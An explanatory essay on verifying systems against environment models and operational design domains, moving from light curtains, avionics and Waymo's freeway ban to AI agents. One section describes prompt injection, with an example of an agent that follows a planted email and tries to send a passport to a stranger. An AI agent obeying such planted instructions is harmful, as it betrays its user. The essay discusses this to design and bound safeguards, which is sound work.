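# Verification against environment models in self-driving cars and avionics, and what it offers AI agents

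## Verifying a system against a model of its environment

Verification against an environment model is a way of showing that a machine will behave safely in surroundings its builders do not control. Engineers use it for driverless cars and aircraft systems, which meet traffic, weather and other people's mistakes in more combinations than anyone can list. They state the conditions under which the system may operate (for an automated vehicle, its operational design domain), describe what the surroundings may do under those conditions, and test the system or prove theorems about it against that description. Once the system is in service, they watch for departures from the description. They also submit the evidence to an authority, often as a structured argument called a safety case. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to send email, spend money and change files, also face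 more situations than anyone can list, which raises the question of how much of the method applies to them.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a design, as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a property to check, φ. The procedure outputs yes or no to whether S satisfies φ in E. A yes sometimes comes with a proof, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that violates φ.

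The claim is written S ∥ E ⊨ φ, where ∥ means that the system S and the environment model E run together, and ⊨ means that every run they can produce has the property φ. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car as the system, with traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings as its environment. The two form a closed loop. When the car brakes, the gap ahead grows, the driver behind reacts, and the sensors then register a different scene. A fixed list of inputs cannot represent this, because the inputs depend on what the car has just done, so E has to describe how the surroundings respond.

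### A worked example: the light curtain

A factory machine is simple enough to show the whole argument. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous moving part, say a blade, and the machine stops when somebody breaks a beam. Suppose it needs 0.5 s to stop and people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s. The three inputs are then:

- S: the blade is at rest 0.5 s after a beam breaks, and stays at rest until someone resets the machine.
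- E: t seconds after breaking the beam, a person has advanced at most 1.6 × t metres.
- φ: nobody reaches the blade while it is moving.

If the curtain is 0.8 m from the blade, the person covers less than 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m before the half second is up, so they cannot reach the blade before it stops. The blade stays still after that. φ therefore holds in all of the infinitely many runs that E allows, whether the person walks quickly or slowly, hesitates or turns back.

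Now suppose someone runs at the machine at 4 m/s. The blade takes 0.5 s to stop, but the runner reaches it after 0.2 s, so it is still moving when they collide, even though every step of the proof was correct.

The numbers are close to those in real use. The German accident insurers' guidance, DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The American workplace regulator's guidance, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, assumes the same speed (63 inches per second) for a hand. The international standard for placing such guards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers only people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling.

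The real formulas also add allowances that the example leaves out. DGUV calculates the distance for a robot that stops in 0.3 s. Speed times time gives only 0.48 m, but the required distance is 0.973 m, mostly because a forearm can reach through the sensing zone before the sensor registers it. The 0.8 m proof also makes the easily overlooked assumption that a person is a single point that the curtain detects at once.

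### How a correct proof can mislead

The runner is a case of the world doing something that E excludes, and *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a larger one. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have revealed the problem, since people write both the program and its specification in terms of the same model.

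An assumption can also fail without anybody noticing. The curtain produces the same signal for a walker and a runner, so if the factory speeds up its line and workers start to hurry, the machine's records look normal until someone gets hurt. A second row of beams half a metre further out would expose the change, because a person moving at 1.6 m/s takes about 0.31 s to get from one row to the other, while a person moving at 4 m/s takes 0.125 s. The extra row would not save that runner, who has 1.3 m to cover and would cover 2 m before the blade stopped, but engineers could use it to learn that their assumption no longer held. Smith also describes a case of this kind, in which an operator mistakenly mounted a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack on a computer that then took over from a failed primary machine. For some tense moments, people took the simulation for a real attack.

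Or φ may leave out the harm that matters. A machine that stops on time but throws a splinter into someone's eye satisfies φ as written above. The ISO standard excludes ejected material, noise and radiation from its scope. Smith gives the example of a program that must factor a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This is an expert's judgement, not a count, but if she is right, the main risk lies in errors in φ and E, which rechecking the proof would not catch.

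### Over-approximation and contracts

One defence against surprises is to make E an over-approximation, which allows at least everything the real environment can do. A proof against such an E holds in reality even if E is wrong in detail. For example, if E lets people approach at 13 m/s, faster than any sprinter on record, it covers the runner. But the guard distance then becomes 6.5 m, and in most workshops the machine would stop whenever anybody walked past.

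Seshia and colleagues describe the same trade-off in software. Over-approximation has worked well for device drivers and for the protocols that keep processors' copies of memory consistent, where a well-defined interface separates the system from its environment. For a car in city traffic, they expect it to produce "too many spurious bug reports" to be useful. If E allows every nearby vehicle to swerve at any moment, the verifier will find a crash for any car that moves, however good its design. Engineers can add probabilities to E so that a wild swerve counts as rare, but then someone has to show that the probabilities are right.

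Assume-guarantee contracts instead make the dependence on the environment part of the specification. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela et al., 2023) gives the standard definition. A property is a set of behaviours, and a component is the set of behaviours one can observe from it. A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. An environment E fits the contract if E ⊆ A. A component M implements the contract if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E that fits. This is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, so each behaviour of M either meets the guarantee or lies outside the assumption.

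*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) makes explicit that, because of that "or", a state that the assumption excludes satisfies the contract whatever happens in it. The machine therefore does not break its contract when it injures the runner.

Contracts are most useful when several suppliers build one system. OSHA's formula divides the total stopping time among the sensor, the control system and the machine, with a further allowance for variation in the brakes. The sensor supplier might guarantee a signal within 0.1 s of the beam being broken, and the brake supplier might assume that signal and guarantee that the blade stops within 0.4 s of it. The first guarantee satisfies the second supplier's assumption, so together they ensure that the blade stops within half a second of the beam being broken. Once the engineers have matched the suppliers' guarantees to one another's assumptions,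 the assumptions left over are about the outside world, such as that people walk rather than run. No supplier can guarantee these, so the evidence for them has to come from outside the proof.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the environment model behind it are right for the real world.

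*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), by Poddey, Brade and colleagues at Bosch, distinguishes verification from validation by what people can describe completely. Verification compares descriptions that someone could, at least in principle, state completely. Validation deals with the system's purpose, its context and the thing actually built, none of which anyone can state completely. Developers rely on assumptions, many of them unspoken, at every step from an idea to written requirements to a formal model to code. If one is false, the system can pass every check against its specification and still be unsafe.

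Testing does not automatically close this gap. A test rig that pushes a dummy through the light curtain at 1.6 m/s will report success every day for years. Poddey and colleagues call such a result a misleading argument and consider it much worse than missing evidence, because the test appears to confirm an assumption it was built on. Smith had made a similar point about simulation. A simulator is itself built from a model, so running a program in one doesn't show whether the model fits the world. He considered a proof at best "added insurance" on top of experience in real use.

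The same gap appears in current work on AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) sets out two conditions for closing it. *Fidelity* requires that the records a system reasons about remain a valid description of the world as events unfold. *Adequacy* requires that any world matching rule-compliant records is safe. In the paper's example, a record showing a payment within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. The paper's theorem about safety in the world assumes both conditions, so whoever deploys the system still has to establish them for each service.

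### Open contexts

For a light curtain the gap is manageable, because the relevant facts about people are mainly how fast they move and how far they can reach. Poddey and colleagues use the term *open context* for surroundings that have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions and that keep changing after the product's release. The design partly determines which of these matter. Metal structures may matter to a car that relies on radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. Engineers therefore cannot finish the environment model before choosing the hardware.

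On their account, therefore, no complex system in an open context is ever free of risk. The realistic goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and they want developers to make each assumption explicit, supply evidence for it, and keep checking it after release with "assumption monitors". These monitors must not share the limitations of the model they check. If reality departs from the model in a harmful way and no monitor covers the departure, developers first learn of it from an accident.

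Seshia and colleagues approached the problem from formal verification, in a paper whose first version dates from 2016. They write that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that E should contain, let alone all the behaviours. Human drivers make this harder. A model of them can be learned from data, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the data and on which features the designer included. The paper challenges the field to find a way of modelling environments that supports provable guarantees despite this much uncertainty.

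Their own proposal reverses the procedure. The engineer starts from S and φ and works out which assumptions about the environment would suffice, choosing ones that the system can check while it runs. For the light curtain, with a stopping time T and a guard distance d, φ holds for any approach speed up to d/T, which is again 1.6 m/s for 0.8 m and 0.5 s. Ideally the assumption is the weakest one that suffices, though the need to monitor it may require a stronger one. In 2017 they could report only preliminary success in simple cases. A system can also check an assumption only against what its sensors register, a difficulty that the proposal does not obviously remove.

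Roads and airspace are open in this sense, but they are also bounded. Physics sets the firmest limits, since a loaded lorry cannot stop within its own length and an airliner cannot turn on the spot. Traffic law and the rules of the air add further limits by setting who gives way to whom. People break those rules, though, and a model that assumes obedience has the same weakness as the one that assumed everybody walks. Operators can also choose where and when to run a system. Poddey and colleagues give the example of German highways in daytime. Such a restriction removes a great deal from E, provided that something detects when the conditions no longer hold. Smith doubted what proofs could offer, but even he counted the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport among the relatively systematic domains, where people have defined the relevant objects and relationships in advance. He added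 that landing systems combine computers with people "because the unforeseeable happens".

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, for instance to search a mailbox, query a database or book a hotel. *Soteria* (2026) defines an agent as a language model, a set of tools, the state of the external environment and a set of specifications. This closely matches the earlier scheme, with the model and its tools as S. Each call may read or change the environment, and the result feeds into the next step, so the loop is also closed. Mistakes therefore propagate beyond the text to external systems and physical processes, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out.

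Researchers have begun to write assume-guarantee contracts for agents too. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) treats the agent as the component and the sequences of tool calls it can produce as its behaviours. A guarantee might require that every refund request eventually gets the prescribed response. The assumption is what the environment must supply for the guarantee to apply.

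Such assumptions are harder to defend for an agent than for a blade because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent may then follow them against its user's wishes. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent arranging a family's trip. It downloads the latest emails, finds one that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to an unfamiliar address, and tries to send it there. The writer of a planted instruction chooses the words for their effect on S, whereas people who walk up to a factory machine do not choose their speed to defeat the guard. An assumption that no incoming message contains such instructions therefore fails if even one stranger sends one. Whether guarantees for such agents need a verified model of their environment at all is disputed.

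## Operational design domains for cars, aircraft and AI agents

The simplest way to shrink an environment model is to limit where and when the machine runs. For road vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) is the written record of those limits. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the standard definition from J3016, a document of the engineering society SAE. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and any features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent.

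An ODD lists the conditions a system is intended to operate in, while an environment model describes what can happen in those conditions. If an ODD includes streets with cyclists, for example, the environment model has to describe what a cyclist may do there, such as how sharply one can swerve. A developer who includes heavy rain in the ODD has committed to designing for it, but still needs evidence that the car drives safely in it.

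### How engineers write an ODD

The international standard ISO 34503 sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed surroundings, such as road types and junctions, and temporary structures, such as road works. Environmental conditions cover weather and light. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle's own motion. Engineers can write these conditions as a table or in a form that software can read. OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM, uses YAML, which pairs names with values in plain text. If a line pairs rainfall with a range of 0 to 10 mm per hour, a program can check a sensor reading against that range or use the range to select test cases.

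In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. They consider many of these dependencies almost impossible to define in advance, especially those involving weather.

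Aviation has long dealt with such dependencies. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and load in which it can fly safely, and its limits depend on one another. In a level turn at 60° of bank, the wings have to carry twice the aircraft's weight, which raises the stalling speed by a factor of √2. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in straight flight therefore stalls at about 141 knots in that turn, so 120 knots is safe in straight flight but too slow for the turn.

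The flight envelope describes the whole aircraft. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operational design domain much as the automotive industry does, and Christensen and colleagues note that this definition extends to any AI-based system and so to the learned component inside it. This matters because a component can have a narrower domain than the aircraft. For example, a camera system that recognises runways might fail when the sun is low, even though the aircraft itself still flies well.

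### A short ODD for a robotaxi

Here is what an ODD might look like for an imaginary robotaxi service, using the ISO groups:

| Group | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Paved streets in a mapped area of 40 km², with speed limits up to 50 km/h and gradients up to 8% | Freeways, level crossings, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night, dry or wet roads, visibility of at least 40 m | Snow, ice, standing water |
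| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians; own speed up to 50 km/h | Parades, police directing traffic |

The ODD permits a situation in which the car cannot stop in time, even though every row looks reasonable. Suppose the car takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road. From 50 km/h it stops in about 23 m. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 39 m, just within the 40 m it can see. If the wet road also slopes downhill at 8%, gravity reduces the braking by roughly 0.8 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to about 50 m. The gradient, wet surface, visibility and speed are each within range, but in combination the car could hit something it sees too late. The ODD needs a rule that limits speed according to the other three conditions.

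The right-hand column has a different weakness, which is that the car may not recognise some of the conditions it has to avoid. It can easily stay off freeways because they are on its map, but the map doesn't show road works that a crew set up that morning, so the car has to recognise those itself. The developer excluded road works because the car handles them badly, quite possibly because it doesn't recognise them well.

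Whoever writes an ODD has to decide whether unlisted conditions, such as a burst water main or a film crew's fake police car, count as inside or outside it. Counting them as outside is safer in theory, but every street has some feature that nobody listed, so a car that applied the rule strictly could never drive.

By contrast, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets few fixed limits. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, filed it in California for its driverless service. It covers all road types, including freeways, rural roads and driveways, along with all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It firmly excludes only places outside the mapped area and driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Waymo reserves the right to tighten the limits from day to day. The car also tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets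 heavier, so its behaviour handles one of the dependencies above. When a car meets conditions outside the limits then in force, it should be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state such as a stop at the roadside. The statement mentions neither road works nor police directing traffic, so on a plain reading the domain includes both.

### Categories that people choose

All of these entries are in human terms, which Ryan and McDermid consider a mistake for systems that learn. They argue that the traditional approach works for physical parts because engineers build a part for a temperature range and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. It also works when a human operator understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers did. A neural network meets neither condition, because it receives arrays of numbers, and the features that affect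 its output may not correspond to rain, darkness or anything else with a name.

They give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. Nobody would think to exclude murals from an ODD, and the scene would meet every condition on weather, light and road type. They also cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle. The automated system kept changing its classification of her and lost its record of her path each time. They think more detailed categories and more test cases would "plug a few more holes" but might give engineers false confidence.

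They propose that engineers probe the trained network to find where it works, then design monitors and other protections for the conditions where it does not. They admit that they do not know how feasible this is. Somebody would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms that a safety analysis can use, and each round of retraining could change where the network works.

A partial answer is to derive the conditions from recorded data, so that experts do not have to guess the boundaries. Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded situation as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around each point they place a smooth bump whose height is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Bumps are wide where recorded points lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. For a new situation x, the method combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the bumps into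 a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the recorded situations and decide what share of valid ones they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 10%. If they also have examples of situations outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bumps nearest those examples until each example scores below a fixed limit.

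The researchers tested this on preliminary versions of two components of ACAS X, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. ACAS X is a family of airborne collision avoidance systems that compute their advice from a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters. The true ODD was known in advance, so the researchers could check the result against it with a million test points for each component. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted every point. But at the threshold for 10% mistaken exclusions, it recovered only 59% of the valid points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain.

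The method is also much better at excluding gaps in the data than the obvious alternative, the tightest convex shape around all the points. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical component's data, the convex shape included 55% of the test points from that region. Their method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied the region's points as counterexamples.

This replaces guesses about ranges with evidence, but I doubt that it meets Ryan and McDermid's objection.

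People still choose the axes. If the recordings contain only speed, altitude and weather, the method will find the shape of the data along those axes and will never detect a mural. The paper also notes that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, and that dense data can include unsafe conditions. It does not test what happens when conditions in service drift away from those in the recordings, and it presents the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case.

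### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026, Waymo cars mishandled two conditions missing from Waymo's statement. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the events that led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

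Waymo already knew about the problem with closures. It had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it described more than a dozen of them in a recall report to the federal regulator. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

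On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only in California. Potter reports that Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the state's freeways.

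Waymo also filed two recalls on 19 November, which covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), one concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this and was still working on a remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for that problem on 6 November.

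A better list would not remove the difficulty this collision illustrates, because an ODD refers to the actual state of the road and the car can act only on its estimate of that state. The officer was still directing traffic when the car lost sight of the signals, so the car's perception had changed but the condition had not.

The hazard was construction zones, but a DMV ban on entering them would have relied on the same ability that had failed. The DMV therefore excluded all freeways, which a car can identify from a map. This narrows the domain dependably, but it also rules out the freeway trips that would have gone well. The exclusion is incomplete, because city streets have road works too and Waymo's cars can still enter the intersections involved in the hand-signal recall.

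Relying on software fixes alone is also risky. The same Claims Journal report describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### Khlaaf's taxonomy for general models

The DMV could remove freeways from Waymo's permit because the permit described where its cars were meant to drive. Most general-purpose AI models have been deployed without such a description. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes evaluating their safety intractable. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and both change with the use. A false statement about a drug might be a nuisance in a pub quiz but fatal in a hospital. Without a stated use, an assessor would have to consider an unlimited number of applications, each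 with its own risks.

Her comparison is with aircraft. Regulators approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain at once. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, within an ODD that has five categories:

- **Application or domain**: the field of use, such as health, law, finance or transport.
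- **Users and agents**: everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses and people who supervise it. Khlaaf wants the supervisor's actual role spelled out, since "human in the loop" can mean anything from correcting errors to merely being present.
- **Vector**: the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, the model, an interface or a sensor.
- **Protected characteristics**: attributes such as age, disability, religion and language, because harms often fall unevenly.
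- **Assets**: what the organisation could lose, including data, money and computing capacity.

Khlaaf also distinguishes system requirements, which state what a system is for, from safety requirements, which state what it must not do to others. Her example of a system requirement is that an automated car should get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user "travelling at legal speeds" to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². Legal speed is an assumption about the environment, like the walking speed in the light-curtain proof, so a car could satisfy the requirement and still cause a crash by cutting in front of a speeding driver.

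The case for stating a use is strong, but Khlaaf's taxonomy serves a different purpose from the ISO one. The ISO taxonomy lists conditions, such as "wet roads", that may or may not hold at a given moment, whereas hers lists headings, such as "religion" or "training data", under which an analyst looks for possible harms. It gives a risk assessor a thorough checklist, but a running agent could not use most of it to decide whether to continue. Khlaaf also doesn't say how to estimate the likelihood of each harm, which she considers an unsolved problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

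### An ODD that an agent checks as it works

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes a domain that an agent can check while it works. Let W be the set of all states of the world that the agent could encounter. The ODD is a certified subset of W, and every guarantee about the agent lapses outside it. Five dimensions define the subset:

- **Physical**: geometry, obstacles and how things move.
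- **Perceptual**: which sensors work and what they can see.
- **Contextual**: time of day, how many people are present, and which areas are open.
- **Governance**: who has authorised what, and which policies apply where.
- **Social or normative**: privacy, and roles that only certain people may perform.

The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow existing practice for vehicles. The paper adds the other two because an agent works inside institutions. For example, a hospital may forbid a robot from using a corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is capable of driving down it.

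The paper also limits what an agent may do inside the ODD by defining an *autonomy envelope* with three parts: the level of autonomy L, the set of permitted actions and tools Π, and the horizon H, which is how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. The envelope should shrink as conditions get worse. For instance, an agent might lose permission to delete files but keep permission to read them.

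Three layers then check a plan, each with an assume-guarantee contract. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a care-home robot to Rooms 12, 15 and 18 to see whether the residents need water. The *user layer* checks the plan against the caregiver's request, the home's policies and ethical rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that enters a room during a rest period or takes an active camera through a bathroom. The *operational layer* then compares the observed state of the world with the ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The *functional layer* controls the robot's movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of the robot's arm. If rearranged furniture blocks the robot's way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this so that the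 layers above can revise the plan.

The contracts form a chain. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees that the robot stays inside the ODD, which the functional layer assumes.

The paper claims that any safe design needs at least three layers because the information arrives at three different times. The request exists before the robot senses its surroundings, the state of the world is available only afterward, and the robot's path exists only once it moves. A single program could do all the checking, but it would still contain the same three stages, and an auditor could not see the boundaries between them.

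That argument is convincing for a robot, but it depends on requirements that fit a web agent less well. One is that the authorisation check must be complete before the system observes the world. An agent that books a trip has to look at prices before it can make a definite plan, so the user layer must either approve limits instead of a plan or review the plan again after every search. A web agent also has no continuous motion to control, so the nearest equivalent of the functional layer would probably be a check on each tool call just before it runs.

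Language models in particular have trouble recognising when a request falls outside their domain. The paper cites measurements in which leading models, without a dedicated checker, missed about 12% of such requests when they were plainly worded and about 71% when they were reworded adversarially. It therefore assigns the decision to a separate checker that always makes the same decision for the same estimate of the world. The decision can still be wrong if the estimate is wrong, for example when a car has lost sight of a police officer.

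### What three good layers add up to

The chain gives a formula for the probability that all three guarantees hold:

Pr(safe) = Pr(U) × Pr(O given U) × Pr(F given U and O)

Here U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. The formula is exact even if the layers do not fail independently, because each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier events. For the care-home robot, the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 give a joint probability of about 0.857.

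Suppose an agent does better, with 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The product is about 0.94, so roughly one task in seventeen breaks at least one guarantee. If the agent performs ten tasks that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 0.54. To raise that chance to 0.99, each layer could fail only about once in 3,000 tasks.

Independence between tasks is an extra assumption, and it is doubtful because the same model performs all of them. Without it, the probability that all ten go well could be anywhere from about 0.41, if failures never coincide, to 0.94, if they always do. These figures are not accident rates, because a broken guarantee does not always lead to harm.

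The paper also gives formulas for engineers who lack the conditional probabilities. If they know only each layer's overall success rate, they can add the three rates and subtract 2 to get a valid minimum. For rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, it is 0.77. The paper then adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together and wrongly presents the result as a higher minimum. The result is a maximum, because when all three layers fail at once, the formula subtracts that event three times and adds it back three times, which counts it as safe. In the paper's own figures, the supposed minimum is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826.

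Obtaining trustworthy inputs is harder than calculating the bounds. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply. Layers that use the same language model can all fail for the same reason. When the developer updates the model, someone has to measure the probabilities again. The paper therefore treats its bounds as a target for certification, and nobody can issue certificates based on them until researchers solve these problems.

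### Limits on where agents may act

Developers of browser agents already restrict their products in simpler ways. When Anthropic began piloting its Claude model as an agent in Chrome in August 2025, it blocked categories of website including financial services, adult content and pirated material. OpenAI's Atlas browser, released in October 2025, let users run its agent while logged out of their accounts. Developers can also use an allowlist, which confines the agent to named sites.

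A blocklist leaves a new website inside the domain until someone classifies it, whereas an allowlist keeps it outside, so the agent would miss a cheaper hotel on a site that nobody listed. Running the agent logged out does not restrict which sites it can visit, but it limits the damage the agent can do, since an agent that is not signed in to a mailbox cannot send email from it. None of these measures controls what a permitted page contains, such as the reviews written by strangers on a reputable travel site.

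An ODD for an agent that books travel could combine such limits with the five dimensions above. The table gives a hypothetical example for a trip by two people, with the website in place of the physical surroundings.

| Dimension | Condition | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical (here, the site) | The agent opens only twelve listed booking sites | Yes, by comparing each address with the list |
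| Perceptual | The page has loaded and shows a price and a currency | Yes, in most cases |
| Perceptual | The price includes every compulsory charge | No; a hotel may add a fee at the desk |
| Contextual | The dates match the request and fall within six months | Yes |
| Contextual | The hotel exists and matches its description | No; reviews and photographs are only indirect evidence |
| Contextual | No page or email contains instructions planted for the agent | No; a filter catches only some of them |
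| Governance | The account holder gave the instruction | Partly; software can check the login but not who is typing |
| Governance | Online payments total at most €1,500 | Yes, if the card issuer declines anything above that |
| Social | Both travellers agreed to share their passport details | Partly; software can find a recorded consent but not tell whether it is genuine |
| Social | The booking is one that the travellers would want | No; the agent can only ask |

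The software can check addresses, dates and amounts, which the developer, the user or the bank controls, but not whether a hotel is honest or what the travellers would prefer. The developer could do as the DMV did and exclude a broader category that software can recognise. For example, the agent could refuse every hotel that does not take full payment in advance through the booking site. This would rule out many honest hotels and make an unexpected fee at the desk less likely, though still possible.

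The developer could also limit what the agent can do on its own. For example, the agent might search freely but need approval before it pays, have no tool for emailing new addresses, and stop for a check after forty tool calls. Approval helps most with the last row of the table, because the travellers know what they want. It does little about the hidden charge, because they see the same page and price as the agent.

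## What operating experience alone can show

An operational design domain narrows what an environment model has to describe, but someone still has to write the model. The alternative is to run the system in its real surroundings without a model and count the failures. Real streets contain the murals, burst water mains and speeding drivers that a model's author might forget, and a record of use includes them as often as they occur. How much the record can prove depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

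### The 3/p rule

Suppose that each trial, which might be a mile, a flight hour or a task, fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a system this bad would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

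The 3/p approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the exact answer is 299 trials without a failure, and the approximation gives 300. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p.

The 95% does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. A system that fails once in 100 trials still passes this test about 5% of the time. If 99 out of every 100 systems tested were that bad, most of those that passed would be bad too.

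### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

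A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test for deaths, since it would cause about three in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how many miles a developer would need if some people died. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the developer would need about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

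Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the timescales silly in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place, and a fleet that size is already in mass use. He added that American regulators can see that most airliner types have had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether one new type will be as safe.

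### One failure in a billion flight hours

In certification practice, the usual target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours over a 30-year lifetime, so it would need about 900 years to complete the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such a low rate is desirable. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, that fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one over the 30 years.

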